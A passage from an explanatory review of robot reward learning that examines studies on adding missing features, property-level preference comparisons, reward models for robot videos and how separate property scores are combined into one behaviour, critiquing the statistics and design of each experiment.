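Refining on both labels worked best, while refining on either one alone was no better than keeping the original policy, and usually worse. But each condition had only five trials, so going from 60 to 100 percent means two more successes, and the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap. The higher scores are more persuasive, but they use the same scale as the quality labels, and all the training labels came from one person. The team set the values and weights by hand for each kind of produce, so the robot didn't learn how much thickness should count.

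The reward contains no term for force. The robot reads the force sensor, but it learns from the labels only which peels are good. In a separate test on potatoes, removing the force readings from the original policy lowered its success from four peels in five to three in five, and its average score from 5.9 to 5.2. Learning from these labels suits tasks where too much force causes visible damage. It would be less useful for wiping varnish, where damage may appear only after months of wiping.

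### Teaching a missing feature by hand

Sometimes a robot has no feature at all for the property that a person cares about. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, gave people a way to add one. In their example, a robot arm carries a cup over a laptop and a person pushes it aside:

1. The robot estimates how well its existing features can explain the push. If they explain it poorly, it concludes that a feature is missing.
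2. The person guides the arm from a position where the property is strong, directly above the laptop, to one where it is weak, a comfortable distance away. They repeat this from several heights and in several directions. Each movement is called a feature trace.
3. A neural network learns to give each position in a trace a higher value than all the later ones.
4. The robot adds the network to its reward as a new feature with a weight of zero, then uses the original push to adjust the weight.

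The third step applies the Bradley–Terry formula to pairs of positions in a trace, replacing the reward with the network's output, a number between 0 and 1. A few movements provide a lot of training data, because a trace with 20 recorded positions contains 20 × 19/2 = 190 ordered pairs, and ten such traces give 1,900. To put the traces on a common scale, the program adds 90 more pairs, in which it treats the ten starting points as equal to one another and does the same for the ten end points.

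Bobu and colleagues used a real arm with seven joints to test six features, including distance from a laptop, distance from a person and keeping a cup upright. They also ran a user study in simulation. Their method needed less human input than a network that learned the reward from demonstrations of the whole task, and its rewards worked better in new situations. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach so that people can teach every feature separately before teaching the robot how to combine them.

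The owner of the table could try to teach gentleness this way by pressing the sponge down hard and gradually easing off, but the robot would need force readings among its inputs. Bobu and colleagues used only the positions of joints and objects and the orientation of the gripper. With those inputs, the network might learn the height of the sponge instead. Even in their own experiments, spurious cues made training on positions and orientations together so difficult that they reported results for networks that used only one or the other.

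Unnecessary motion is even harder to teach with traces. The network gives a value to one situation at a time, and the same gripper position can be on a direct route or a pointless detour. The network would also need information about the path so far.

### Learning a missing feature from choices

Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, tried to learn a missing feature from people's overall comparisons. Experts had written four features for the simulated car: staying in lane, keeping its speed, heading along the road and avoiding collisions. A small neural network supplied a fifth. Training adjusted the network and the weights on all five features together to better predict people's choices.

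Fifteen people with driving licences each compared 100 pairs of trajectories, then another 75 for testing. The extra feature improved predictions for 14 of them, by 2 to 21 percent. The exception was the person whose choices the original four features already predicted best. The best trajectories for different people were almost identical with four features but varied more with five.

This method requires no extra feedback, but nobody chooses what the new feature will measure. For one driver, the network's output depended on the car's heading, its distance from the other car and whether it stayed on the road. That mixture helped predict choices, but it isn't a property the driver could name and ask for more of.

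The network also couldn't distinguish being in front of the other car from being behind it, because it received only the distance between the two cars. When Katz and colleagues added an input showing whether the gap was growing or shrinking, the feature for this driver began to favour being in front. The extra input didn't have the same effect for everyone. A robot without force readings has a similar problem, and more comparisons can't supply the missing information.

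### Describing the feature in words

Newer methods let people describe the missing feature. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system in which a language model interprets a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" If no existing feature covers the correction, the model names a new one and writes the code to calculate it, in this case the distance to the laptop. It can then broaden the feature to cover all electronics and remove features that don't matter, such as the distance to a bowl. The robot learns the weights separately, from demonstrations.

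Adding features isn't always enough. In a simple grid world, where behaviour was scored from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible), an earlier method that only adds features scored 1.00 when a feature was missing but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow, for example when it covered one hot appliance but not another. In tests that also included a simulated arm and corrections from real people, FLEX consistently achieved higher rewards than other ways of editing features.

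A language model could easily write the formula for peak force or directness. But the code for peak force would still need a force sensor, and the code for directness would count the detour around the cup as waste unless the model included an exception for it.

A robot that already has the right features can detect which ones a person's demonstrations left unclear. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, then asks for new demonstrations that address them, rather than for comparisons. The team tested this in simulation and with people teaching a real robot arm. The method could help a robot that measures force but hasn't learned how much it matters. A robot that doesn't measure force couldn't detect the variation, so it wouldn't ask about it.

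## Does comparing trajectories one property at a time produce better robots?

People can judge unnecessary motion by watching a whole trajectory, even though it is hard to teach a robot to avoid it by guiding the arm. Torne and colleagues developed a training method that uses such judgements, Freeform Preference Learning, and tested it on a real robot arm. Averaged over four tasks, the arm succeeded 75 percent of the time after training on property-level comparisons and 34 percent after training on roughly as many overall comparisons. Factors other than the type of comparison could also have produced this large gap.

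### Judging two videos

Annotators see two complete attempts side by side on a web page. For each property on a list, they pick the attempt they prefer or mark the two as equivalent. The researchers wrote the list in advance for three of the tasks. For the fourth, the toast task, annotators first typed in the properties they wanted to judge.

The owner of the kitchen table might compare wipes A and B and answer "B" for gentleness, "A" for speed and "equivalent" for cleanliness. The program would keep the first two answers and discard the third. That wastes a little information, since a tie suggests that both wipes should get about the same score for cleanliness.

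A property's name can mislead annotators. One property in the toast task was called "destroying the toast". Annotators pick the attempt they prefer, so a high score on this property should mean that the toast stayed whole. An annotator who took the name literally and picked the more destructive attempt would teach the robot to destroy the toast.

### Scoring a video on a named property

The reward model starts from Qwen 3.5 VL 4B, a pretrained network that takes text and images as input. It receives a question such as "What is the score for speed?", followed by images from two cameras, one on the robot's wrist and one that views the whole scene. It returns a number g for each sampled moment, and the score of the trajectory is the sum:

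score(trajectory, property) = Σᵢ g(images up to moment i, property)

Each number can depend on what has happened so far, but not on what happens later. The number for a plate in the right place can therefore be lower if the robot dropped it there.

Torne and colleagues trained a single network for all properties. Separate networks would have required a fixed list of properties, and answers labelled "speed", "fast" and "efficient" would have been split among three networks, each with a third of the data. A single network that already relates these words can learn from all the answers together.

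Training uses the Bradley–Terry formula once for every property that the annotator judged, and adds up the penalties:

penalty for a pair = −Σ log σ(score of the preferred trajectory − score of the other)

Here σ is the logistic function, and the sum runs over the judged properties. With invented scores for the owner's two answers, the calculation looks like this:

| Property | Score of A | Score of B | Owner's answer | Probability of that answer | Penalty |
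|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentleness | 1.0 | 3.0 | B | 88% | 0.13 |
| Speed | 0.5 | 1.0 | A | 38% | 0.97 |
| Total | | | | | 1.10 |

Nearly all the penalty comes from speed, so training mainly raises A's speed score relative to B's. B can keep its high score for gentleness. A single overall answer would not have recorded that A was faster.

The scores then go to a reward-conditioned policy, which receives a target score for each property as part of its instructions.

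### Four tasks on one arm

All four tasks used a Franka arm, a model common in research laboratories:

- **Setting a table.** The robot puts out a large plate, a small plate, a cup and cutlery. The position of the small plate determines how formal the setting is.
- **Plating toast.** The robot moves toast from a tray to a plate, ideally with a spatula.
- **Folding shorts.** The robot makes three folds, each of which halves the garment.
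- **Placing a cube.** The robot puts a cube into one of three coloured bowls, whichever the team asks for.

The team compared five ways of training the arm. The simplest was to imitate the recorded demonstrations, which varied in quality. Another was to imitate these together with the robot's own successful attempts. Two versions used overall comparisons, one with as many pairs of videos as the property-level method and one with about as many answers. Both of these used the same kind of policy as the property-level method, but with one score instead of several. These are the success rates, with standard errors:

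| Trained on | Table | Toast | Shorts | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 0.15 ± 0.08 | 0.10 ± 0.07 | 0.33 ± 0.10 | 0.31 ± 0.04 |
| Demonstrations and successful attempts | 0.65 ± 0.04 | 0.30 ± 0.10 | 0.25 ± 0.10 | 0.29 ± 0.10 | 0.37 ± 0.04 |
| Overall comparisons, same pairs | 0.64 ± 0.06 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.25 ± 0.10 | 0.43 ± 0.11 | 0.33 ± 0.04 |
| Overall comparisons, similar number of answers | 0.77 ± 0.03 | 0.10 ± 0.07 | 0.30 ± 0.10 | 0.19 ± 0.09 | 0.34 ± 0.04 |
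| Property-level comparisons | 0.94 ± 0.02 | 0.70 ± 0.10 | 0.55 ± 0.11 | 0.81 ± 0.09 | 0.75 ± 0.04 |

Property-level comparisons came first in every task. On average they beat the next best method, imitating successful attempts, by 38 percentage points.

With 20 attempts per method, some of these differences are much more reliable than others. In the toast task, the gap between 14 successes and 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. In folding, the gap was 11 to 6, a difference of 0.25 with a standard error of about 0.15, which could well be chance. The figures for setting the table must include partial credit, because 20 all-or-nothing attempts with a success rate of 0.68 would have a standard error of 0.10, not 0.05. So 0.94 probably means that the robot got nearly everything right in most attempts, not that 94 percent of its tables were perfect.

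The standard errors also don't include random variation between training runs. The team trained each method three times in simulation, but for the real arm it reports only the 20 attempts. Training again on the same labels might have given somewhat different results.

### The cube task

In the cube task, an overall score can't reflect which bowl the robot was asked to use. An attempt that puts the cube neatly into the blue bowl is good if someone asked for blue and bad if they asked for orange, but a reward model trained on overall comparisons gives it the same score either way. A robot that ignores the request will pick the right bowl a third of the time, and the four other methods all scored between 0.19 and 0.43, roughly what guessing would achieve.

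The property-level method treated "blue bowl", "orange bowl" and "yellow bowl" as three properties, and Torne and colleagues asked for a bowl by setting a high target on one of them. They designed the task to test whether the robot could follow such a request, and the result shows that it can. But the result is little evidence that property-level comparisons are a better way to teach quality. Adding the bowl's name to each recording might have let the imitating robots do the same without any comparisons.

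Without the cube, property-level comparisons average 0.73, compared with 0.39 for overall comparisons with a similar number of answers and 0.40 for imitating successful attempts. The lead over the next best method shrinks from 38 points to 33, so the main result doesn't depend on the cube.

### Toast on the floor, plates from a height

Overall comparisons produced their worst results on the toast task. The robot never succeeded after training on overall comparisons of the same pairs, and it succeeded twice after training on about five times as many answers. It succeeded three times after imitating the demonstrations, both good and bad.

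Torne and colleagues blame the noisy answers people gave when they had to weigh hygiene against dropped toast. With property-level comparisons, an annotator could prefer one attempt for hygiene and the other for plating. This explanation fits the result, though the team didn't measure how often annotators contradicted themselves. It also didn't try the simpler remedy of telling annotators how to rank the considerations, for example by putting hygiene first.

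Robots trained to imitate successful attempts failed in a different way. When setting the table, they learned where the plates belonged but often dropped them instead of putting them down. The training counted imperfect attempts as successes, which encouraged the dropping, but counting only flawless ones would have left too few to learn from.

Overall comparisons improved when they were matched to property-level ones by number of answers rather than by pairs, which gave them more answers to learn from. Success rose from 0.64 to 0.77 on the table task and from 0.25 to 0.30 on the shorts task. In a simulated task of putting two objects into containers, the two methods were much closer when matched this way, at 0.79 for overall comparisons and 0.84 for property-level ones. Overall comparisons may be able to work on a real arm but need far more data.

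### Scores that rise at the right moment

Torne and colleagues plotted how the scores changed during one attempt at setting the table. The scores for the large plate, small plate, cup and cutlery each rose when the robot placed that item. The score from the model trained on overall comparisons instead spiked at the wrong time, near the end.

Nobody had marked where each stage began, and training compared only the totals. The points still ended up in the right places, probably because the moments involving the cup reliably separate better cup placements from worse ones. Other moments vary too, but across hundreds of pairs their variation doesn't correlate with the answers about the cup.

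However, some of the property names also identify a stage of the task, such as "quality of placement of cup" and, in the folding task, "quality of 1st fold". The researchers had therefore divided each of these tasks into stages in words, even if they hadn't marked the stages in the videos. Gentleness has no stage of its own, so the toast task is closer to what the owner of the kitchen table needs, because its properties, such as speed, smoothness and hygiene, apply to the whole attempt. The plotted attempt came from the table task, though.

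The scores could also be well timed because the model has learned that robots usually place the cup about two thirds of the way through, and raises the cup's score at that time whatever happens. Liang and colleagues tested 27 robot reward models on 1,117 videos of real attempts, including some where the robot moved without achieving anything and others where it achieved something and then undid it. They found that moment-by-moment scores followed the course of the attempt more closely than the actual state of the task. A video in which the robot places the cup and then knocks it over would test Torne and colleagues' model better than one in which everything goes in order.

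The robot's success is only partial evidence that the scores were good. Liang and colleagues point out that a policy's performance reflects the reward model, the learning algorithm and the control system together. The policies trained on overall comparisons used the same learning algorithm but received one score, while those trained on property-level comparisons received between three and ten. The real-robot results therefore can't separate the benefit of better answers from the benefit of giving the policy a more detailed description of each attempt.

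### Equal pairs, equal answers or equal time

Annotators gave property-level answers about 1.85 times as fast as overall ones, but a longer list of properties wouldn't make them much faster. Suppose watching a pair takes w seconds and each answer takes a further a seconds. An overall answer then costs w + a, and a property-level answer costs w/5 + a if there are five per pair. For the first to be 1.85 times the second, w has to be about 1.35a. Even with an endless list of properties, answers could then be at most 2.35 times as fast. (This assumes that an overall answer takes no longer to decide on than an answer about one property, which seems doubtful for the toast.)

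With five properties, a pair takes about 2.7 times as long to judge as it does with one overall answer, so what counts as a fair comparison depends on what is held equal. Annotators in the toast task judged 295 pairs and gave 1,477 property-level answers. Overall comparisons could match this in three ways:

| Held equal | Number of overall comparisons | Annotators' time, relative to property-level | Success |
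|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 295 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| Time | About 800 | 1 | Not tested |
| Answers | 1,492 | 1.9 | 0.10 |

Giving both methods the same number of video pairs shows whether it is worth asking more questions about videos that someone will watch anyway. It doesn't show whether questions about individual properties are better, because the method that asks them gets five times as many answers. Giving both methods the same number of answers comes closer to showing that, since it tests whether the robot learns more from an answer about one property than from an overall answer. But the overall method then gets more videos and almost twice as much of the annotators' time.

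Time matters most to anyone paying annotators. The team didn't run an equal-time comparison for the toast, but it would have used 800 overall comparisons, which is between the two amounts the team tested. Both of those went badly, so 800 probably would have too. The same reasoning applies to setting the table, where equal time would mean about 880 overall comparisons. The robot scored 0.64 with 325 and 0.77 with 1,625, both well short of 0.94.

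The folding task happened to come close to an equal-time test. Annotators judged 239 pairs on up to ten properties each, so matching the number of answers could have required 2,390 overall comparisons. The team considered that too costly and stopped at 1,336. By the 1.85 figure, ten answers on each of 239 pairs take about as long as 1,290 overall comparisons, so the overall method got slightly more annotation time and a little over half as many answers. Property-level comparisons did better, 0.55 to 0.30, but this difference is also the one most easily explained by chance.

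The match may also have been incomplete for the table and the cube, where the paper describes more properties than its label counts include. The cube's count covers three properties, but the description lists speed and smoothness as well as the three bowls. If annotators also answered on the extra properties, the property-level method had more answers than the label counts include.

### Forty-one names for a few properties

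The word "freeform" fits only one of the four tasks well. In the toast task, annotators used 41 different names for properties, but Torne and colleagues' own grouping puts them all under six topics. The three largest were plating quality, hygiene and speed, with 288, 284 and 283 mentions across only 295 pairs. Annotators therefore seem to have judged almost every pair on the same few properties in slightly different words, although Torne and colleagues take the 41 names as a sign of how varied people's criteria are. The policy was given five properties.

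Letting people write their own list may still help, because a researcher might not have thought of hygiene. The toast task also produced the largest gain apart from the cube task. But the team didn't train a second toast robot on a preset list, so the experiment can't show whether letting people choose the properties contributed to that gain.

Differences in wording could distort the reward model's scores for the videos. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, gave vision-language models the same robot recordings with the task reworded, and asked them to score progress from 1 to 5. When only synonyms changed, GPT-5.1 gave 15 percent of the recordings both a failing and a passing score. When the rewording turned an action into a description of the result, or the reverse, the share rose to 30 percent. The rates were much lower for two models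 trained specifically on robot recordings, at 3 percent for synonyms and 9 and 11 percent for the larger changes.

Torne and colleagues also trained their model on robot recordings, so it is probably more like the stable models, although it learned from only a few hundred pairs per task. Jeung and colleagues reworded whole tasks but didn't test different names for the same property. An easy test would be to score the same toast videos for "hygiene" and for "cleanliness" and see whether the order changes. This would be worth doing because Jeung and colleagues found that models with fewer contradictions picked better attempts from a set, even when the models' average errors were similar.

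### Judging a robot that keeps improving

Training ran in rounds, each with new attempts to compare. In the early rounds of the folding task, many answers were about whether each fold happened at all. Once the robot folded reliably, a larger share were about wrinkles and the alignment of the finished garment.

Torne and colleagues explain that annotators wrote their own properties and so moved on to whatever the robot was still getting wrong. But the paper also lists folding among the tasks with preset properties. A preset list could produce much the same shift, because the program drops ties. If both robots in a pair make the first fold well, annotators mark them as equivalent on that fold and the program drops that answer, while answers about wrinkles remain. Either way, the useful answers shift towards finer details without anyone redesigning the reward. An overall comparison would also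 adapt, but the robot would have to infer that people had started to care about wrinkles.

The annotators may have been three of the paper's four authors, whom its note on contributions credits with the real-robot experiments, including the collection of preferences. If so, they knew what the method needed, which might explain why their answers covered the same topics so regularly. They would also have known which answers were meant for the rival method. Someone with no background in robotics might name vaguer properties, or use "smooth" for the motion in one video and for the finished fold in the next. The team measured success rates and didn't ask new people which of the final robots they preferred.

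There seems to be no replication yet. The nearest thing to independent support is a study by Merker and colleagues, whose robot learned a better reward when it told people which property to focus on. Their program interprets each answer as if no other property existed, so each answer is in effect a comparison on one property. The reward improved more when the program also discarded what it had wrongly inferred about those properties from demonstrations. This supports the idea that people give better answers about one property at a time, but the study involved no physical robot and no videos of failed attempts.

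### Damage instead of force

None of the four tasks included a measurement of force. The reward model received only images and text, and annotators judged the properties closest to force (damage to the toast, damage to the surroundings and carefulness) from video alone. The example instructions for setting the table include target scores for the placement of the four items and for formality, but not for carefulness, so the robot may have learned to put plates down gently because annotators counted a dropped plate as badly placed.

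The reward model received less visual information than the annotators did. It was given images of 20 moments from each attempt, at 128 by 128 pixels, with the moments between 10 and 60 recorded steps apart depending on the task. If the arm knocked hard against the table between two of those moments, the images would show it only if something had moved or broken. An arm that pressed far too hard on varnish without leaving a mark would look careful in the images.

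The model's output probably wouldn't reveal the problem either, since it returns a gentleness score whether or not the video shows how gentle the robot was. None of the 27 reward models that Liang and colleagues tested gave any signal when the camera view needed to judge the task was missing.

Properties that a sensor can measure may not need annotators. Kang, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling*, note that Freeform Preference Learning needs new human comparisons in every round, and replace them with formulas. Their program measures a property such as speed in every successful attempt, sorts the attempts into four equal groups from worst to best, and trains the policy with the group number as part of its instructions. The robot then makes new attempts with the best group as its target, and the program repeats the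 measuring and sorting.

They tested this on a Franka arm with the same kind of set-up as Torne and colleagues. One task was to carry a tray of wine glasses, which people steering the arm managed in only 50 of 382 attempts. Training for a level tray reduced the average tilt from 3.8 to 2.8 degrees compared with plain imitation, and success rose from 30.7 to 42.0 percent over the rounds. The other task was to pick cans from a conveyor belt, and training for speed raised the arm's rate from 8.2 to 13.0 cans a minute.

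In Kang and colleagues' simulations, a robot that imitated its successful attempts without any measure of quality succeeded more often but didn't perform the task any better, a problem similar to the dropped plates. A formula for hygiene or good plating would be hard to write, but the kitchen robot could sort its own wipes by peak force without its owner having to judge them on video. Kang and colleagues didn't try force, and they didn't compare their method with Freeform Preference Learning.

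## How do judgements on separate properties become one behaviour?

Suppose the robot has learned from property-level comparisons that wipe B was gentler and wipe A was faster. It still doesn't know which of them to repeat. Here are invented scores for the two wipes, with totals for two owners who weight the properties differently:

| | Wipe A | Wipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Gentleness score | 1.0 | 3.0 |
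| Speed score | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Total with 70% of the weight on gentleness | 1.45 | 2.40 |
| Total with 30% of the weight on gentleness | 2.05 | 1.60 |

The owners agree on how gentle and how fast each wipe was, but the first prefers wipe B and the second prefers wipe A. B scores higher overall whenever gentleness has more than 43 percent of the weight. More comparisons on gentleness or speed won't show whether its weight is above that threshold.

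Giving both properties equal weight favours the one people can judge more reliably. The scores come from the Bradley–Terry formula, so the gap between two wipes' scores on a property reflects how reliably people can tell them apart. If 99 percent of answers agree on which wipe was faster, the gap in speed is 4.6 points. If only 75 percent agree on which was gentler, because many annotators couldn't see the force and guessed, the gap in gentleness is 1.1 points. Equal weights would then count the difference in speed about four times as much as the difference in gentleness, even if the force was ruining the varnish.

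Someone can settle the trade-off between the properties before training, by choosing weights and training the policy on the weighted sum of the scores. Alternatively, the policy can learn to respond to each score separately, which lets whoever uses the robot choose the trade-off.

### Adding up the scores

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MAPL*, used a weighted sum to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk at a commanded speed. No person judged the walking. GPT-5-mini, a language model, compared pairs of trajectories, using numbers from six moments of each instead of video. It ranked every pair on three properties:

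- **Velocity:** how closely the robot's speed and turning matched the command.
- **Stability:** whether its body stayed about 0.34 m above the ground without bouncing or rocking.
- **Smoothness:** how much the commands to its joints changed, and whether its feet stumbled.

The reward model is one network with three output heads, which are separate final layers on top of shared ones. Each head learns from the rankings on its own property and scores every moment of a trajectory. The program then combines the scores:

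total score = 1.5 × velocity + 1.0 × stability + 0.1 × smoothness

The team set these weights by hand for flat ground and gentle waves. They raised the weight on smoothness to 0.25 for stairs and obstacles, where stumbling matters more. The prompts, which the team describes as generic and easy to write, also contain trade-offs. For example, the velocity prompt makes straight-line speed count three times as much as turning.

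The robot's reward at each moment is the change in the total score since the previous moment. If the score goes from 2 to 5 and then to 4, the robot earns 3 points and loses 1. This seems to give nothing to a robot that keeps walking well, but reinforcement learning usually counts later rewards slightly less than earlier ones. It multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, here 0.99, for every step of delay. Over an endless walk, the discounted changes add up to:

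Σ γᵗ × (scoreₜ₊₁ − scoreₜ) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × scoreₜ₊₁ − score₀

The policy can't affect the starting score, score₀, so the right-hand side is largest when the scores stay high. So in principle, rewarding changes in score favours the same policy as rewarding the scores themselves.

Rewarding scores directly and rewarding changes in scores can have different effects when an attempt ends early, for example because the robot falls. The Bradley–Terry formula fixes only the differences between scores, so the scores could all be negative. A robot rewarded with negative scores could get a higher total by falling quickly. Rewarding changes instead in effect makes the final bad score last forever. This may be one reason why MAPL's policies did much worse when the team rewarded scores directly. The team's explanation is that rewarding changes makes learning more efficient.

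### Did separate rankings help?

The team checked GPT-5-mini's rankings of 100 pairs against a reward function written by an expert. They also tested the prompt from LAPP, an earlier method that trains walking robots on a language model's overall rankings.

| What GPT-5-mini ranked | Overall | Velocity | Stability | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, one prompt | 63% | | | |
| Overall quality, LAPP's prompt | 68% | | | |
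| Three properties, one prompt | | 67% | 67% | 98% |
| Three properties, separate prompts and repeated queries | | 88% | 76% | 98% |

Overall rankings were 63 percent accurate, and rankings on single properties were between 76 and 98 percent accurate. This difference does not show that separating the properties raised accuracy, because the rankings had to match different references. An overall ranking had to agree with the expert's full reward, which has ten terms, while a ranking on one property only had to agree with the part of the reward for that property.

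Part of the gain also came from how the team prompted GPT-5-mini. With a single prompt for all three properties, accuracy on velocity and stability was 67 percent, and 100 pairs are too few to distinguish that from 63 percent. Accuracy rose to 88 percent on velocity and 76 percent on stability when the team used a separate prompt for each property and took the majority of several answers. The separate prompts may have mattered more than the repetition, because policies trained with one query per ranking ended up nearly as good as those trained with several, at least on flat ground.

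Smoothness reached 98 percent either way, perhaps because it was the easiest question. Its prompt gave the total change in joint commands, so GPT-5-mini often only had to find the smaller number. A fairer test of the whole method would measure how often the weighted total of the three learned scores agreed with the expert's full reward, but the paper doesn't report this.

Chen, Lin and colleagues trained each reward model on 500 pairs and used it to train five policies. On each of the four terrains, MAPL's policies followed the commanded speed about as well as policies trained on the expert's reward, or better. They also kept the robot's body closer to level and to the right height. The expert's reward penalises large torques, collisions and other faults, so a robot trained on it may follow the commanded speed less accurately to avoid them.

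LAPP did far worse and never learned a useful way to walk. It normally adds its learned reward to a carefully designed one that comes with the simulated environment, but the team removed the designed reward because MAPL doesn't use one. LAPP's failure therefore shows that it needs the designed reward, not that overall rankings work badly when LAPP is used as intended. The team also didn't train a policy using MAPL's own method with overall rankings, which would have tested the effect of separating the properties most directly.

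### A small weight on an essential property

To find out which properties were necessary, the team trained more policies with one or two of the three removed and scored them with the expert's reward. The robot learned almost nothing from velocity alone, stability alone or the two together. It learned something from smoothness alone, and its reward with all three properties was nearly twice its reward with the best pair.

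That is surprising, because smoothness has only 0.1 of a total weight of 2.6, or 4 percent. The smoothness head may produce larger gaps in score than the other heads. GPT-5-mini ranked smoothness almost perfectly, and consistent rankings lead to large gaps under the Bradley–Terry formula. If a property's gaps are large enough, it can affect the total score more than properties with higher weights. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't give the range of each head's scores, but those ranges are worth checking before setting such weights by hand.

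The exact weights on velocity and stability made little difference as long as they were large, but a large weight on smoothness made the results worse. The team conclude that it is enough to know roughly which properties matter most. This is reassuring for someone who just wants the robot to walk. But the team graded every version by the same expert's idea of good walking, so an owner who would accept a slower robot to get a smoother one might have preferred the larger weight on smoothness.

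Liu, Kong and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Preference Alignment via Pareto Exploration*, reduce the guesswork by having a language model write several partial reward functions and a program fit the weights between them to people's preferences. The resulting rewards outperformed expert-designed ones on most tasks. But a policy trained on any fixed weighted sum has only one trade-off built in, so an owner with different priorities needs another policy.

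A weighted sum also can't select every sensible compromise. Suppose the robot can wipe in three ways. The first scores 10 for gentleness and 0 for speed, the second scores 0 for gentleness and 10 for speed, and the third scores 4 for both. With any weights that add up to 1, the third way gets a total of 4 and at least one of the others gets 5 or more. The robot will therefore never choose the third way, even if its owner prefers it.

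### Giving the policy target scores

Torne and colleagues keep the scores separate and train a reward-conditioned policy. The reward model first scores every recorded attempt on every property. The policy then learns to imitate all the attempts, good and bad, with each attempt's own scores as part of its input:

penalty = −Σ log P(recorded action | situation, property 1, score 1, …, property K, score K)

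The penalty is low when the policy gives a high probability to the action the robot took in that situation during an attempt with those scores. A rough, fast wipe is therefore still useful for training as an example of what to do when the gentleness score is low and the speed score is high. When the owner later enters the scores they want, such as 4 for both properties, the policy picks actions that resemble those from attempts with similar scores.

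Raw scores are hard to choose because they have no natural range, so the program standardises them by subtracting each property's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If gentleness scores average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a wipe that scored 3.0 becomes +2.0, or two standard deviations gentler than average. Standardising also puts easily visible and barely visible properties on a common scale, though it can't correct wrong answers about the barely visible ones.

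On the real arm, the standardised scores go into the instruction text. In one example for the cube task, the instruction to put the cube in the bowl is followed by scores of −0.5 for the blue bowl, 2.0 for the orange one and −0.3 for the yellow one. An example for the toast task gives 0.5 for speed and −2.1 for hygiene, which would describe an attempt slightly faster than average and far less hygienic.

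Properties can still conflict when the policy is given target scores. If no recorded wipe was both very gentle and very fast, a target of +2 on both calls for a combination the policy wasn't trained on. It might manage the combination or produce a wipe that is neither. Torne and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose suitable targets and suggest automating the choice in future work. The list of properties is also fixed once training begins, so the owner can't add quietness afterwards.

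### Combining a place with a speed

Torne and colleagues tested whether such a policy can produce a combination that was missing from its recordings. In their simulation, an arm places a nut on one of two pegs. The 200 demonstrations included fast and slow placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right, and the goal was a fast placement on the right. Annotators compared 100 pairs on speed and on choice of peg.

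The team then asked for the left peg instead, without retraining. These results compare the property-level method with overall comparisons using the same number of answers, and with weighted regression, which also trains on the property-level scores. Steps are the average time to success, and throughput appears to be the number of successes per 300 steps.

| | Right peg: success | Steps | Throughput | Left peg: success | Steps | Throughput |
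|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property-level, separate targets | 1.00 | 253 | 1.19 | 1.00 | 242 | 1.24 |
| Overall comparisons, one target | 0.95 | 392 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 391 | 0.74 |
| Property-level, weighted regression | 0.90 | 334 | 0.83 | 0.09 | 292 | 0.09 |

With separate targets, the robot placed the nut on the right peg faster than in any demonstration for that peg. It must have learned what speed looks like from the left peg and applied it to the right. With overall comparisons, it succeeded almost as often but stayed slow.

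The left-peg results are harder to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that only the property-level policy could be redirected, because the policy trained on overall comparisons also succeeded there 96 percent of the time. The paper doesn't explain how the team redirected that policy, but setting a low target score would probably work, because the annotators had wanted the right peg. The lowest scores would go to attempts that were both slow and on the wrong peg, which is consistent with the 391 steps. So a single score may be enough to switch between two options, but it doesn't let anyone change the peg and keep the speed.

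This is good evidence that a policy can recombine properties, though the team designed the task to test this. Speed and choice of peg don't conflict, since an arm can move quickly to either peg. But gentleness and speed often do, and it may be physically impossible to wipe with the sponge as gently and quickly as the owner would like.

### Better labels or better training?

The results were different on the other simulated task, where the robot had to put a piece of bread and then a can into the correct boxes without dropping either. Annotators compared 70 pairs on five properties, such as whether the robot had dropped the bread. All figures come from three training runs.

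| Source of the scores | How the policy learned from them | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Property-level comparisons | Separate targets | 0.84 ± 0.09 |
| Overall comparisons, same number of answers | One target | 0.79 ± 0.06 |
| Overall comparisons, same pairs | One target | 0.73 ± 0.04 |
| Property-level comparisons | Weighted regression | 0.18 ± 0.08 |
| Success, failure and time taken | One target | 0.17 ± 0.06 |

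With the same number of answers, property-level comparisons led by 0.05 (standard error about 0.11), so the experiment doesn't show that they were better. Changing how the policy learned had a far larger effect. Weighted regression used the same kind of property-level reward model, but its success rate was 66 percentage points lower.

Weighted regression also trains the policy to imitate recorded attempts, but it gives more weight to attempts with higher combined scores and gives the policy no targets. It differs from the full method both in merging the properties into one score and in how it trains the policy. Merging is probably not the main problem, since the policies trained on overall comparisons also had only one score and still reached 0.79.

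The weighted regression may also have been unusually weak. The paper's text describes averaging the scores for all the properties, but its formula adds them before applying an exponential. Suppose an attempt scores one point above average on each of the five properties. It counts e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as much as an average attempt if the scores are averaged, but e⁵ ≈ 148 times as much if they are added. With added scores, the policy may imitate only a handful of recordings.

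Target scores didn't guarantee success either. Another policy, with targets based on whether attempts succeeded and how long they took, reached only 0.17. So the robot seems to have needed both scores learned from people's comparisons and a training method that uses targets. Whether people compared whole attempts or separate properties mattered much less in this task.

Two further tests would help show where the benefit comes from. One would average the property-level scores and give the policy that single number as its target. If the robot still did well, the benefit would come from the property-level answers rather than the separate targets. The other would use weighted regression with overall comparisons. Torne and colleagues report neither test. They also report no weighted regression results for the real arm, where property-level comparisons had a much larger lead.

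### Changing the weights after training

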